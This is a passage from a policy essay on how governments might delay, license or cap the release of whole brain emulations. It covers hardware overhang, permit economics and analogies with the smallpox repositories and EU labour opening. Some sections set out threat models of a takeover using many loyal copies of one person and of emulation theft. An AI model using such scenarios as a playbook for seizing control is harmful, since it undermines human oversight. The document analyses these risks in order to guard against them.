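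The bigger problem with the calculation is its starting date. Nobody will have a human emulation in 2026, and Schons's optimistic date is the late 2040s. The table shows what happens at 49% a year for different arrival dates of the first emulation. The last column gives the price of enough computers to run the 900,000 emulated lawyers in the earlier example.

| First emulation | Emulated hour on arrival | Costs $200 or less from | Computers for 900,000 copies |
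|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $8,000–$40,000 | 2035–2039 | $470 trillion |
| 2036 | $150–$740 | 2036–2039 | $8.7 trillion |
| 2048 | $1–$6 | 2048 | $72 billion |
| 2058 | 2–11 cents | 2058 | $1.3 billion |

Moving the first emulation from 2026 to 2036 would hardly protect anyone's wages, because mass use has to wait for cheaper computers in either case. The delay would only remove the years in which people could learn from a few expensive emulations. Hanson's objection is strongest in this situation.

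Delaying arrival from 2048 to 2058 would postpone mass use by the full ten years. Emulations would be cheaper than human professionals from the first day in 2048, so there would be no slow period of adoption for the delay to remove. The change would still be more abrupt when it came. In 2048, computers to run 900,000 emulated lawyers would cost slightly more than the world spent on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, but in 2058 a single large company could buy them. Wages would also fall further, because copying would stop only when pay reached the cost of running an emulation, which would be lower by then.

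Few trends this steep last for 32 years, so the bottom row is the least reliable. If Schons is roughly right about the date, though, a delay would provide meaningful extra time but make the jump at the end bigger.

### Which input should come last

In *Hurry Or Delay Ems?*, Hanson wrote that civilization would be especially vulnerable to collapse, or to a seizure of central power, during the emulation transition. He thought the transition would be least disruptive if computing power was the last input to mature and most disruptive if neuron models were last, so he weakly favoured slowing the development of the computers that emulations need.

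The post does not explain the ranking, but Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) gives reasons that support it. If computers come last, researchers will already have emulated smaller animals, and everyone will be able to see that emulating a human only requires more hardware. If neuron models come last, the breakthrough may arrive suddenly, perhaps after outsiders have seen no progress for a long time and stopped watching the field. If scanning comes last, a few scanned brains may serve as templates for a great many emulations, which is the inequality Hanson feared.

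Evidence from flies and mice suggests that neuron models are the furthest behind. Even if nobody interferes, they are therefore the most likely to arrive last, which is the order Hanson considered most disruptive. This is a problem for anyone who wants a delay, because slowing neuron models would postpone the first emulation more than slowing anything else would, but each year of delay would also add to the overhang.

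In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) concluded that the danger of emulation probably depends on the order of the research that leads to it. Broadly, they thought it safer for emulation to arrive sooner, because processors would be slower then and its effects more gradual.

They also thought it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because the population of emulations would then start out larger. Suppose laboratories have stored scans of 10,000 people by the time someone works out the neuron models. All 10,000 could start work in the same month, and a client who wanted an emulated lawyer could choose among several. If the neuron models were ready first, copies of the first person scanned would be the only emulations for hire until the second scan was finished, and they might fill most of the jobs. A larger group would also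 make it harder for one person, or one person's employer, to control all emulated labour.

Eckersley and Sandberg call this second prediction weaker and more dependent on the scenario, and it conflicts with their first. If 10,000 people were scanned before anyone understood neurons, neuron models would come last, and computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime. The transition would then be more equal among the people scanned but more sudden for everyone else. Hanson cared about both inequality and suddenness, but his ranking deals only with disruption. At $4 billion a scan, 10,000 scans would cost $40 trillion, so the choice would arise only after scanning had become thousands of times cheaper.

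The paper's other main condition is computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg consider emulation comparatively safe, and would favour developing it openly, if owners can keep control of their processors. They expect it to destabilize relations between states if processing time is easy to steal. Delay could also make this theft easier. A thief who wanted to run a stolen emulation today would need 20,000 chips in constant communication, and the owner of a data centre would notice if they went missing. If computing per dollar grows 49% a year, the computing for one emulation would cost about as much by 2051 as a single H100 did in 2025, and the thief could break into machines in ordinary offices one at a time.

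### Sandberg's simulated futures

Sandberg's 2014 model is the most systematic attempt to estimate how large the overhang might be. It generates 100,000 possible futures by drawing uncertain quantities at random, and records when emulation arrives in each and how cheap computing is by then.

For each future, the program first randomly picks how much detail an emulation needs, which determines the computing power required. The average is around the level of detailed electrical activity in neurons, but the level can be coarser or as fine as individual molecules. The program then picks a hardware budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a curve for the future price of computing that is fitted to a random sample of historical data and eventually levels off. Hardware is ready in the year when the budget buys enough computing power to run one emulation at human speed.

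Sandberg's model assumes that serious work on scanning begins at some point in the 30 years after 2014 and takes about ten years, give or take ten. Work on the neuroscience starts at the same time, but Sandberg thought it the hardest part to estimate and gave it a standard deviation of 30 years. Emulation arrives when the scanning, neuroscience and computing hardware are all ready.

Emulation arrives before 2064 in half of the futures where it arrives at all. Only 2.4% have it before 2040. Sandberg repeated the exercise with older prices, and again with computing power growing exponentially without levelling off.

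| Data and curve for computing | Median arrival | Middle half of arrivals | Last input to be ready | Futures where hardware is never good enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 data, levelling off | 2064 | 2053–2080 | Computers 56%, neuroscience 35%, scanning 8% | 20% |
| 2001 data, levelling off | 2059 | 2047–2074 | Neuroscience 51%, computers 32%, scanning 17% | 51% |
| Steady exponential | 2115 | 2101–2129 | Computers in most cases | None |

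The exponential curve gives the latest dates, even though it has no upper limit, because it fits the long-run trend and doesn't capture the faster progress after 2000.

Sandberg measured the overhang as the number of emulations that $1 million of hardware could run on the day the first one works. He assumed that emulations could compete with human workers at roughly one per million dollars. When computers are the last input to arrive, the number is between 0.001 and 1 by definition, because the project can only just afford its machine. When scanning or neuroscience comes last, the number is most often below 1,000, but it reaches several billion in the top quarter of cases and 10¹⁶ in the top tenth. Those extremes occur when the brain is simple to emulate and the discovery comes late. Sandberg was unsure how much weight to give them.

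The memo's $520 million machine works out to 0.002 emulations per million dollars in 2026, which is typical of futures in which computers are the last input. If that number grew 49% a year, it would reach about 12 in 2048 and 670 in 2058.

Power would also limit early emulations more than later ones. In most of Sandberg's futures, the first emulation needs far more power than a living brain, and in a few it needs more than the world's electricity supply, so early emulations would spread slowly even if chips were free. The count reported by The Decoder implies that one emulation today would need about 13 megawatts, compared with about 20 watts for a brain. In futures where the neuroscience comes late, computers are by then efficient enough that power is hardly a constraint.

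Sandberg did not simulate a deliberate delay, but we can work out how one would change his simulated futures. In a future where neuron models are ready in 2065 and computers in 2070, emulation arrives in 2070 with no overhang. If a government holds neuron models back by ten years, emulation arrives in 2075, after computers have had five more years to get cheaper. The ten-year delay postpones emulation by only five years and makes a gradual transition more sudden.

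How often that would happen depends on Sandberg's inputs, which he described as mostly his own guesses and advised readers to treat with great caution. His main result was that sufficient computing power is the last requirement to be met in 56% of futures. That figure now looks too high, because neuron models are so much further behind. Computing power could still come last if emulations need molecular detail, in which case the memo's 20,000 chips would be far too few.

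### When delay would not add to the jump

The objection depends on computers continuing to improve at roughly their present rate. Growth in the computing power sold each year has fallen from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If performance per dollar grew by only 10% a year, emulated work would take 39 to 56 years to fall to the price of human work. A ten-year delay would make computing just 2.6 times cheaper, so waiting would make the transition only a little more sudden.

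Better software could matter more than chips. Updating synapses only when a signal arrives has already cut the memo's estimate from several hundred thousand chips to tens of thousands, with no change in hardware. If software then became a thousand times more efficient, existing chips could run two million copies, more than twice the number needed to push the lawyers' wage down to $10.

How such savings affect the case for delay depends on when programmers find them. Programmers could find some during a delay by experimenting on emulated mice, and those would add to the overhang. They would probably need a working human emulation to find others, since the only way to learn which synapses a lawyer can do without is to remove some and test whether she can still practise law. These later savings would arrive soon after the first emulation, whether it ran in 2048 or 2058, so the slow, expensive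 period that Hanson wants to preserve could end within months even without a delay.

AI might also make the transition sudden, whether or not governments have slowed the field in the preceding decades. The memo estimates that once AI can do the research, a human emulation could follow in 7 to 20 months, which would give legislators little warning.

A footnote in Hanson's 1994 essay suggests another exception. He thought that delaying nanotechnology, unlike delaying emulation, would probably make its arrival less sudden, because ordinary manufacturing would improve in the meantime and narrow the gap. He had no equivalent of improving manufacturing for emulated workers, since he assumed that only people could do most jobs. AI is now that equivalent, and the more office work it takes over before anyone is emulated, the less cheap copies of a lawyer will affect wages.

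AI would not make the copies themselves any safer. Someone who stole Ann's brain state in 2026 would need half a billion dollars' worth of computers to run her once. At the rates in the table, a thief in 2058 could do it for about $1,500.

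## Restricting the first emulations to a few licensed projects

Licensing would let a few inspected organizations run the first emulations as soon as they worked, so unlike a delay, it would not add to the hardware overhang before then. The overhang would return if the scheme ended abruptly. For example, if regulators held down the number of copies for ten years and then abolished licences overnight, the number would jump because computers would have become much cheaper in the meantime.

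### What a licence would have to settle

Cost would limit the number of applicants before any law did. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a written discussion between several researchers including Sandberg, estimates that scanning one brain with current microscopes would require about $120 billion of equipment. After chemical expansion, the tissue would fill about 1.9 cubic metres. One microscope covers 10,000 cubic micrometres a second, so finishing in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes at $200,000 each. One participant imagined an international consortium with 10 to 100 sites. If X-ray beams from particle accelerators could record enough detail, the equipment would cost only about $3 billion, and many governments and large companies could apply.

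Regulators would probably need separate licences for scanning people and for running the resulting emulations. A scanning consortium needs thousands of technicians for a few years. Whoever runs an emulation needs only the file and a computer, but will be responsible for the emulated person for as long as that person exists.

Consent to scanning would be unusually hard to regulate because scanning kills the volunteer. She would have to agree to die without proof that her own scan would work. If technicians later found that they had failed to record an important protein, they could not scan her brain again. Regulators could require successful emulations of mice and perhaps monkeys first, and then accept only people who were already dying. A commenter on the forum LessWrong suggested using brains that cryonics companies have preserved. Those people have less to lose from a failed scan, but they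 agreed to be revived, not to have 1,000 copies of themselves put to work.

A limit on copies would need to cover speed as well as numbers. On current chips, it is far cheaper to speed up one emulation than to run a second. The 20,000 chips needed to hold one person's synapses in memory could run her at up to five times human speed, but they have no room for another person. A project with one such machine might be tempted to run her as fast as possible, and her human colleagues would seem to her to talk at a fifth of their normal speed. A licence could let her choose to run more slowly.

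Inspectors could ask an emulation how the project treats her, an advantage they lack with most dangerous materials. But a project that had mistreated her could restart her from a state saved before the mistreatment, and she would honestly report that nothing had happened. Inspectors would therefore need a log that the project could not alter, recording every save, restart and deletion, and they would need to know where the project kept each saved state.

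A licence would be harder to revoke than to grant, because closing an emulation project would stop the people running on its computers. Another organization would have to take them over. If there were only one licence holder, nobody else would have the staff or machines to do so, and the regulator's threat to revoke the licence would not be very convincing.

### Choosing and testing the first people

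One argument for having few projects is that it would be easier to prevent people from modifying emulations in dangerous ways. A LessWrong post on emulations arriving before AI describes how someone could make small changes to an emulated brain, keep the copies that think best, and repeat the process. Most changes would damage the copy. Because nobody understands brains well, the cleverer survivors might also end up with different values. Going slowly would reduce this danger, but only if everyone capable of the process did so. The author concludes that heavy regulation or a monopoly is safer than wide access, but expects people who worry more about malicious owners than about accidents to disagree.

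The author also worries about who would volunteer. Early scans might fail, so the first volunteers would be unusually willing to take risks. Anyone who then experimented on copies of themselves would also have to be untroubled by damaging some of them. A monopoly could turn such people away.

Shulman wants the first emulations to go through "careful selection, testing, and cultivation". A project could put copies of Ann in staged situations, such as one where they could take a client's money, and watch their software while they decided. All her copies start with the same motives, so what the project learned from some would apply to the rest.

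Even a large trial could miss rare betrayals. If 300 copies of Ann each lived through a year of such tests and none stole, the project could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of copies would steal in a year. Among 900,000 emulated lawyers, that could still mean up to 9,000 thieves. At five times human speed, each copy's year would take 73 days, and at $40,000 an hour per copy, the trial would cost about $21 billion. The result would mean little if Ann had guessed she was being tested.

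Choosing a trustworthy volunteer might not produce a trustworthy emulation. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* compares the effects of small errors in the rules by which synapses change to those of taking a drug for a long time. The emulation might be recognizably the same person with a different temperament, or effectively drunk or insane. The memo also expresses doubt that even a perfect copy would stay trustworthy in circumstances no human has ever faced. Regulators should therefore give more weight to tests of the emulation than to the volunteer's record.

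Cultivation is the hardest part of Shulman's proposal to accept. He describes trying different methods of education on thousands or millions of copies, using the best results as the template for the next generation, and deleting the rest. Projects could also alter the brain software, which he expects would leave most of the copies impaired or mentally ill. Licensing this would permit killing on a scale that no consent rule could easily justify. Regulators could forbid cultivation and still allow selection and some testing, which seem clearly better than scanning whoever can pay.

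### How much time a lead would buy

A project that is years ahead of its rivals could use fast emulations to do more research before they catch up. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon gives the example of the atomic bomb, where she says the United States was four years ahead of the next country. If a leader in emulation had the same advantage and enough hardware to run emulated researchers at 100 to 1,000 times human speed, it would have 400 to 4,000 years of thinking time to make AI safe. It would then have less reason to neglect safety in order to win a race.

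The memo estimates that an emulation would run at five times human speed, so the four years would amount to only 20 for the emulation. The chips take about 11 microseconds to calculate each 100 microseconds of simulated time, so even if signals between them were instantaneous, the emulation could not run faster than about nine times human speed. At 100 times, the chips would have to finish each step within one microsecond, roughly the time a single message takes to cross the network and return. Running one emulated researcher continuously for the four years would cost about $1.4 billion.

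These limits apply to current chips. If the first emulation arrives in the late 2040s, it might fit on a few machines, where signals travel shorter distances, and Salamon's range could then be right. But the extra speed would come from the same hardware overhang that makes a late transition sudden. The more computers have improved by the time emulation works, the more a project gains from a short lead.

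Thinking time is also less useful if researchers have to wait for experiments. Salamon points out that computers would seem slower to fast emulations, and she counts this as an advantage because they could keep better track of the AI programs they were testing. But a month-long AI training run would feel like more than eight years to a researcher running at 100 times human speed. Her argument also requires emulations to arrive before AI is dangerous, which now looks unlikely.

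### What the licence holders would gain

Licences would be extremely valuable. Suppose regulators in the lawyers' example, where clients spend $10 million an hour, limit the number of licence holders but not the number of copies. Each holder then runs the number of copies that earns it the most, given how many the others run.

| Licence holders | Copies at work | Hourly wage | Holders' combined profit per hour |
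|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 216,000 | $32 | $4.7 million |
| 2 | 485,000 | $17 | $3.4 million |
| 5 | 724,000 | $12 | $1.5 million |
| No limit | 900,000 | $10 | $0 |

A monopoly would protect human lawyers better than competition would, but its owner would keep nearly half of what clients spent on legal work, or about $9.4 billion from one profession over a 2,000-hour working year. The state could auction the licences and share out the proceeds, but it would then have a financial reason to keep licences scarce.

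Licensing could also worsen the inequality Hanson feared, in which copies of the first few dozen people scanned fill most jobs. Nobody outside the scheme could scan a rival. Regulators could require each project to scan at least 100 people, but at the memo's estimate of about $4 billion a scan, that would cost each project at least about $400 billion. The rule would be practical only after scanning became much cheaper.

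The holders' political power could be more dangerous than their wealth, because a licensed project would be in the best position to attempt a takeover. Shulman describes a government staffing its army and bureaucracy with copies of a few saved states, all with the same loyalties. An ordinary coup needs the cooperation of thousands of soldiers, any of whom may refuse, but if every soldier is a copy of one officer, the plotters need to persuade only her. Salamon, who on balance thinks emulation would probably improve humanity's chances, also warns that copies of a single person could take over by economic means or by hacking.

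Licensing several projects would make a takeover harder and would help the emulations too. Caplan used the example of Stalin's scientists to argue that employers can use fear on workers who cannot leave. If one project owned all the legal computers, Ann would have nowhere to go. With five projects, the licences could give her the right to move her file between them. But with more projects, more people could steal her or cut corners, so the best number is probably a handful rather than one.

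### Openness and theft

Eckersley and Sandberg would rather avoid this kind of confinement, and tentatively recommend open scientific methods and open-source software, as long as owners can keep control of their computers. They think openness may be more dangerous if computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure.

Licensing depends on secure computers, and it has a clear advantage over open development only when a few heavily guarded sites can be secure but millions of ordinary computers cannot. If security is good everywhere, open development is fairly safe too, and if it is bad everywhere, thieves can also break into the licensed projects and copy the emulations. The intermediate case may well be the real one, since a government can afford to put guards and isolated networks around a few buildings.

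The first saved states would be bulky. By the memo's estimate, the state of one person's synapses takes up 3 to 5 petabytes. Sending 3.5 petabytes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second would take about a month, and carrying it away would take more than 100 hard drives of 30 terabytes each. A project could encrypt the file and divide the key among five officials, at least three of whom would have to agree to unlock it. But the file has to be unlocked while Ann is running, and the staff who maintain her computers would then have their best chance to copy her.

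Backups increase the risk of theft. With only one copy of Ann's state, a fire could kill her, but every extra storage site gives thieves another target. Suppose each site has a 1% chance of theft each year, independently of the others. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one theft is 33% with two sites and 87% with ten. One theft could defeat the scheme, because the thief can make and sell more copies.

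Methods would be even harder to confine than files. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, the forum post that warns about partial emulations, gives reasons to doubt that a large project could keep its discoveries secret: staff take what they know to new jobs, and knowing that something is possible encourages others to try it. The field is so small that a licensed project's former employees would be obvious recruits for an unlicensed one. Once a licensed project announced its first success, everyone would also know that emulation works, even if the project published nothing else.

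A commenter who supports some kinds of brain mapping argued that a bad record is a reason for scepticism, but that each proposal should still be judged on its merits. The post's author replied that funders cannot reliably tell which projects are safe, and compared them to buyers on a used-car lot that probably has a good deal nobody can identify. The commenter is right that someone has to judge each proposal, but a licensing authority would have the same difficulty as the funders. If it licensed only a handful of projects, it would also have few chances to learn from its mistakes.

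Regulators could also let projects publish their software and neuron models, so that outsiders could find errors, while keeping every saved copy of a person secure. This would give Eckersley and Sandberg much of what they want. But anyone with enough microscopes could then make an emulation, so the approach would work only while scanning remained expensive and easy to inspect.

### The two smallpox laboratories

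Governments already restrict one dangerous thing that can multiply, the smallpox virus. Vaccination has eradicated the disease, and only two laboratories may now keep the live virus: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and VECTOR, a Russian state laboratory near Novosibirsk. A 2007 resolution requires the World Health Organization (WHO) to inspect both laboratories every two years and asks it to make the reports public, according to its *Variola virus repository safety inspections*. A standing committee, described in WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, oversees all research that uses live virus.

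The inspectors read documents, examine the building and question the staff. At the CDC in spring 2026, WHO (2026) found nothing that needed immediate correction, but asked for a plan to improve some areas. In an earlier report on the same laboratory, WHO (2017) gave the CDC 30 days to produce such a plan and said that the CDC remained responsible for safety. Nobody has traced an outbreak to either laboratory since the two-site arrangement began.

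The restriction of smallpox virus to two authorized sites has had lapses. In 2014, staff preparing to move a US Food and Drug Administration laboratory found vials from the 1950s labelled "variola", the virus's scientific name, in a Maryland storage room, as The Scientist's *Smallpox Vials Found in FDA Storage* reported. Asher (2026), in *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*, puts the number of smallpox vials at six. Inspecting the two authorized sites could not have revealed them. A licensing scheme that began before anyone had scanned a human brain would avoid such old stocks, but it could still miss an emulation on a forgotten backup drive.

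Inspectors have also missed their two-year schedule. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* shows no inspection of VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023, a gap that includes the pandemic. An emulation running at five times human speed would live through 23 years during that gap. One of the CDC's smallpox freezers was also broken for four months in 2021, according to *One of the CDC's repository freezers for variola virus (smallpox) collection*, a forum's copy of a report to a WHO committee. The CDC keeps its collection in two repositories, and an emulation project would need at least as much protection against a failed disk.

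The arrangement has also lasted longer than planned. Asher writes that WHO has repeatedly postponed destroying the stocks, although a review it commissioned concluded in 2010 that they served no essential public health purpose. Scientists and officials have argued for more than four decades about whether to destroy them. A licensing scheme meant to last only until copying rules existed could persist in the same way, especially if the licence holders were earning billions from it.

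Software would be harder to confine than smallpox. Both can be copied, since a thief could grow more virus from a small sample. But the thief would have to get the sample out of a guarded building and keep it alive, which takes a laboratory and considerable skill, while a file can leave over a network. Scientists already have the full genetic sequence of smallpox, but someone with the sequence would still have to build the virus, whereas someone with Ann's file would need only a computer. Legal controls on information also have a poor record. The commenter on the net-harm post recalls that the United States once put export controls on an algorithm, but they failed to stop it from spreading and a court found them unconstitutional.

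Far more people would want to steal an emulation than a smallpox sample, which has almost no commercial value. A thief could run copies of an emulated lawyer on every computer he could rent and collect wages for the work of each one. The theft could also go unnoticed for longer. Doctors would probably start seeing patients within weeks of a smallpox escape, but a stolen emulation could draft contracts for years for clients who might assume they had hired an ordinary law firm.

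## Releasing emulated labour in stages

Unlike a delay, a staged release puts some emulations to work, so regulators can learn from them before admitting more. It also limits how many emulations run, regardless of who runs them, while licensing determines who may run them and can leave the number to licence holders. Regulators could combine the two by opening the first stage only to licensed projects.

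Caps would matter only once emulations cost less than the people they replace. At the 2026 memo's estimate of $8,000 to $40,000 an hour, hardly any client would hire a copy of Ann, so regulators would get a research period without having to request it. The lawyers' example, in which a copy costs $10 an hour to run, belongs to a later period, when regulators would have to limit the number of copies.

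### A schedule with a test at each step

The schedule below is one possibility, and its numbers are invented. The caps are for emulated lawyers, and any other occupation open at a given step would have a proportional cap.

| Step | Cap and permitted work | Rule on trial | Condition for moving on | Who may halt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 copies, research only | Consent | Every copy who withdraws consent stops work within a day and keeps running | An advocate chosen by the copies |
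| 2 | 1,000 copies, law only | Register | Inspectors find 95 of 100 hidden dummy programs within an hour | The inspectorate |
| 3 | 10,000 copies, law and a few other office jobs | Liability | Insurers pay 95% of proven claims against copies within 90 days | The courts |
| 4 | 100,000 copies, most office jobs | What copies owe displaced workers | Permit money reaches 95% of eligible lawyers within a year | The legislature |
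| 5 | General work, with a tax or no limit | None | None | The legislature |

The consent rule comes first because it can only be tested on copies, and a mistake would harm at most 100 of them. This step would also begin to provide the evidence still missing for rules on voting and on ending copies.

The register should be tested while there are still few enough copies that an unregistered one would be hard to hide among them. When Hanson and Hughes debated enforcement, Hanson mentioned that instead of searching every computer, regulators could estimate how many people a product or service must have taken to produce. If a firm with permits for ten copies drafted as many contracts as fifty lawyers, inspectors would have reason to visit it. Such estimates could only be a hint, because a lawyer with good AI software may also do the work of several.

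Permits, like the register, should count hours of work rather than copies. Suppose operators ran the 1,000 copies in step 2 day and night at five times human speed, restarting each from a rested state whenever she tired. They would do as much work as 21,900 people working 2,000 hours a year, and the wage would fall to $82 instead of $99.

Each cap is ten times the one before, so the wage falls much more at later steps. The first 1,000 copies lower the lawyers' wage by 1%, less than ordinary changes in demand might. With 10,000 copies the wage is 9% below its starting point, and with 100,000 it is 50% below. Regulators would therefore learn almost nothing about wages from step 2 and then cut them nearly in half in step 4. To lower the wage by $10 at a time, they would need caps of roughly 11,000, 25,000, 43,000, 67,000 and 100,000.

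A halt should be short and easy to order. The advocate or the inspectorate could stop new copies for, for example, 90 days, after which the legislature would have to confirm the halt or let it lapse. Moving up a step should require a certificate from an assessor who receives no permit money. The assessor would also need a deadline for reporting, or the schedule could stall at step 2 without anyone deciding to stop there.

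No step tests a voting rule. Copies would have no vote in public elections until the last step, and that exclusion is easier to defend for 100 research subjects than for 100,000 working adults.

### What a reversal would mean for copies already running

If the permit money does not go where it was meant to in step 4 and legislators want to return to the cap of 10,000, there will be 90,000 copies too many, none of whom has broken a rule. Storing them would be less final than deleting them, but they would have no guarantee that a later government would restart them.

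The state could keep the copies running without work. At $10 an hour for each copy, around the clock, this would cost about $7.9 billion a year. Running each copy one day in ten and storing it for the other nine would cost $790 million. If the state had been auctioning permits, its yearly income from the permits would also have dropped, from $8 billion to $1.6 billion. Operators would therefore have to post bonds for the copies' upkeep before making them, while there was still someone to charge.

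The least harmful reversal would let existing copies keep their jobs but forbid the creation of new copies. Copies do not grow old and retire, however, so their number would fall only as some chose to stop. Regulators can halt the growth of the emulated population much more easily than they can shrink it, so they should raise a cap only to a number of copies they are prepared to accept indefinitely.

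A law that protected existing copies would also give employers a reason not to keep any. A firm could do all its work with copies who last an hour, so a reversal would leave nobody to look after. If legislators regard ending such a copy as a killing, they would have to forbid the practice before step 2, because firms would depend on it afterwards.

### What a permit is worth

A permit lets its holder run one copy at human speed for 2,000 hours a year. Its annual value is the hourly wage minus the $10 hourly running cost, multiplied by 2,000.

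| Cap on copies | Hourly wage | One permit, per year | All permits, per year | Each human lawyer's loss, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $99 | $178,000 | $178 million | $2,000 |
| 10,000 | $91 | $162,000 | $1.6 billion | $18,000 |
| 100,000 | $50 | $80,000 | $8 billion | $100,000 |

The value of a permit is also what someone would gain by running a copy without one, before the cost of hiding her. If inspectors catch one illegal copy in ten each year, the fine per copy must exceed $1.78 million at the first cap, and $800,000 at the third, to make the crime unprofitable. A gang with 1,000 hidden copies at the first cap would make about $176 million a year and lower lawyers' wage by only another dollar, too little for anyone to notice the copies that way.

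The caps would be harder to enforce as running costs fell. Hanson guessed that regulators could keep wages at no more than ten times their unregulated level. The $99 wage is just within that limit, at 9.9 times the $10 that copies would earn without a cap. If the running cost later fell to $1, a wage of $50 would be 50 times the unregulated level. Hanson's guess suggests that people would then evade a cap of 100,000 until wages fell to somewhere near $10.

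Who receives the permit's value matters as much as how large that value is. At the third cap, a copy who owns her permit earns $80,000 a year above her running cost. If her employer owns it, competition among willing copies drives her pay down to $10 an hour and the employer keeps the $80,000. The state could collect most of this value by auctioning the permits. The revenue would replace about nine-tenths of the income human lawyers lose at the first two caps and four-fifths at the third, because the rest of that income is spent on running the copies.

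Legislators could also give the permits to the human lawyers. At the third cap, each lawyer would get one permit. If she rented it out, she would earn $50 an hour from her own work and $40 from the permit, a total of $90 compared with the $100 she earned before. Clients would get twice as much legal work for the same money. With 400,000 copies and four permits per lawyer, she would earn $60 an hour. With no cap, the permits would be worthless and she would earn $10.

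Whoever held the permits would lobby against the next step. Raising the cap from 10,000 to 100,000 would cost the owner of a single permit about $82,000 a year. Copies who owned their permits would have as much reason to oppose further copying as human lawyers do. A treasury would collect the same $8 billion a year with 100,000 copies as with 400,000, and nothing with 900,000.

### A tax instead of a cap

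If voters forced politicians to act, Hanson preferred his tax on copies to a ban. He expected total wealth to grow more slowly with the tax than without it, but faster than it would without emulations.

In the example, a tax of $40 for each hour a copy works has the same effect as a cap of 100,000 copies. Copying stops when the wage falls to $50, which just covers the tax and the $10 running cost, and the state collects $8 billion a year. Under either policy, an operator gains $40 an hour by hiding a copy, so the tax needs as many inspectors as the cap. The two policies differ when conditions change in ways regulators did not expect.

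| What happens | Under a cap of 100,000 | Under a tax of $40 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Wage $50, 100,000 copies | Wage $50, 100,000 copies |
| Running cost falls from $10 to $1 | Wage $50, 100,000 copies | Wage $41, 144,000 copies |
| Clients' spending doubles | Wage $100, 100,000 copies | Wage $50, 300,000 copies |

A cap fixes the number of copies but leaves the wage uncertain, while a tax fixes how far the wage stays above the running cost and lets the market determine the number of copies. Early on, controlling the number matters more, because a government can correct a tax or compensate lawyers for a bad year, but nobody can humanely remove 200,000 people created by mistake. Once copying rules have worked for some time, a tax would let the emulated workforce grow with demand without a political fight over every new cap. Auctioning permits would make the change easier,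 because the state could use the permit price to work out which tax would produce the same number of copies.

Hanson also warned against "especially heavy" taxes on emulations. He observed that violence is more common between groups that live apart than between groups that mix, and thought the way to keep the peace was to let emulations live, work and borrow among ordinary people. A tax that takes $40 out of every $50 is surely heavy in his sense, but a cap with auctioned permits has the same problem because the permits take the same amount. Only a lower tax would avoid it, and that would allow more copies and lower wages.

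In his comment on the debate, Brin thought a tax on rapid copying would also encourage emulations to make fewer copies and invest more in each, as human parents do with children. He accepted that the tax might make the poorest copies even poorer.

### How EU countries opened their labour markets after 2004

European governments have admitted a large number of cheaper workers in stages, though no government has done this with a workforce that can copy itself. When ten countries joined the European Union in May 2004, the 15 existing members could restrict workers from eight of them, all in central and eastern Europe, under a formula known as "2 plus 3 plus 2". According to the European Commission's *Report on the Functioning of the Transitional Arrangements* (2006), each member applied its own rules for the first two years and could extend them for three more by notifying the Commission. If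 a government sent no notice, its labour market opened automatically. It could keep the limits for the last two years only if its labour market faced a serious disturbance or the threat of one. All the limits ended on 30 April 2011.

Ireland, Sweden and the United Kingdom opened their labour markets immediately, though the UK required the new workers to register. Finland, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain followed in 2006, the Netherlands and Luxembourg in 2007, and France in 2008, according to the European Commission's *The impact of free movement of workers* (2008). Belgium and Denmark opened in 2009, and Germany and Austria in 2011, according to Barker's *A timeline of freedom of movement in the European Economic Area* (2024).

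Britain received far more people than a study for the Home Office had predicted. The study forecast net immigration of 5,000 to 13,000 a year from the eight countries. *Measuring and Predicting Immigration from Eastern Europe*, by the House of Lords Select Committee on Economic Affairs, gives the official figure for 2005 and 2006 as 66,000 a year, five times the top of that range. An average of 216,000 workers a year registered in the same period, but many stayed only briefly.

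The forecasters had little data on migration from these countries to Britain, so they estimated their model from the history of other countries. They also assumed that all 15 members would open their labour markets together. Christian Dustmann, one of the forecasters, said in the Select Committee on Economic Affairs' *Minutes of Evidence* (2007) that this was the general understanding when they published the study in November 2003, but that many governments backed out in the last months before enlargement. He was "absolutely sure" that fewer people would have come to Britain if Germany had opened its labour market.

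Dustmann later told the fact-checking charity Full Fact that a rough figure would have been 46,000 a year if Germany stayed closed. Full Fact's *Faulty figures or misinterpretation?* shows that he added 33,000, a third of the people expected to move to Germany each year, to the 13,000. The total is close to the official average of about 50,000 a year up to 2010, which is probably too low. But he worked out his figure afterwards, and according to the original study, only a "small fraction" of those people would come to Britain instead.

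Britain did not cap arrivals, so nothing held them to the forecast when it proved wrong. A tax on copies would have the same weakness. Under a cap, a bad forecast would change the price of permits rather than the number of copies, and regulators could learn from that price before admitting more emulations.

### Diversion and evasion

Dustmann is more certain about Germany than the evidence warrants. In *Labour mobility within the EU*, Fic, Holland and colleagues (2011) tracked where citizens of the eight countries lived within the 15 older members. Germany's share fell from just over 50% in 2003 to under 30% in 2009, while Britain's rose from about 15% to over 35%. They compared the yearly changes in each country's share with its population, income, unemployment and restrictions. Restrictions explained only about 20% of the shift in Britain's and Germany's shares, and low British unemployment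 explained more.

They treat the 20% as a lower bound, because their model left much of the movement unexplained and recorded only whether a country had restrictions, not how strict they were. But Britain was already receiving more of these migrants than Germany in 2002 and 2003, and Sweden opened its market without gaining much of a share. The European Commission's 2006 report found no direct link between restrictions and the number of arrivals, but it relied on less than two years of patchy data. The restrictions probably diverted some workers to Britain, though they were not the main reason so many came.

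Fic and colleagues expected the diversion to be permanent, because migrants tend to go where earlier migrants from their country already live. Similarly, if one country opened to emulations first and became the place where law firms found emulated staff, the firms might stay there after other countries opened.

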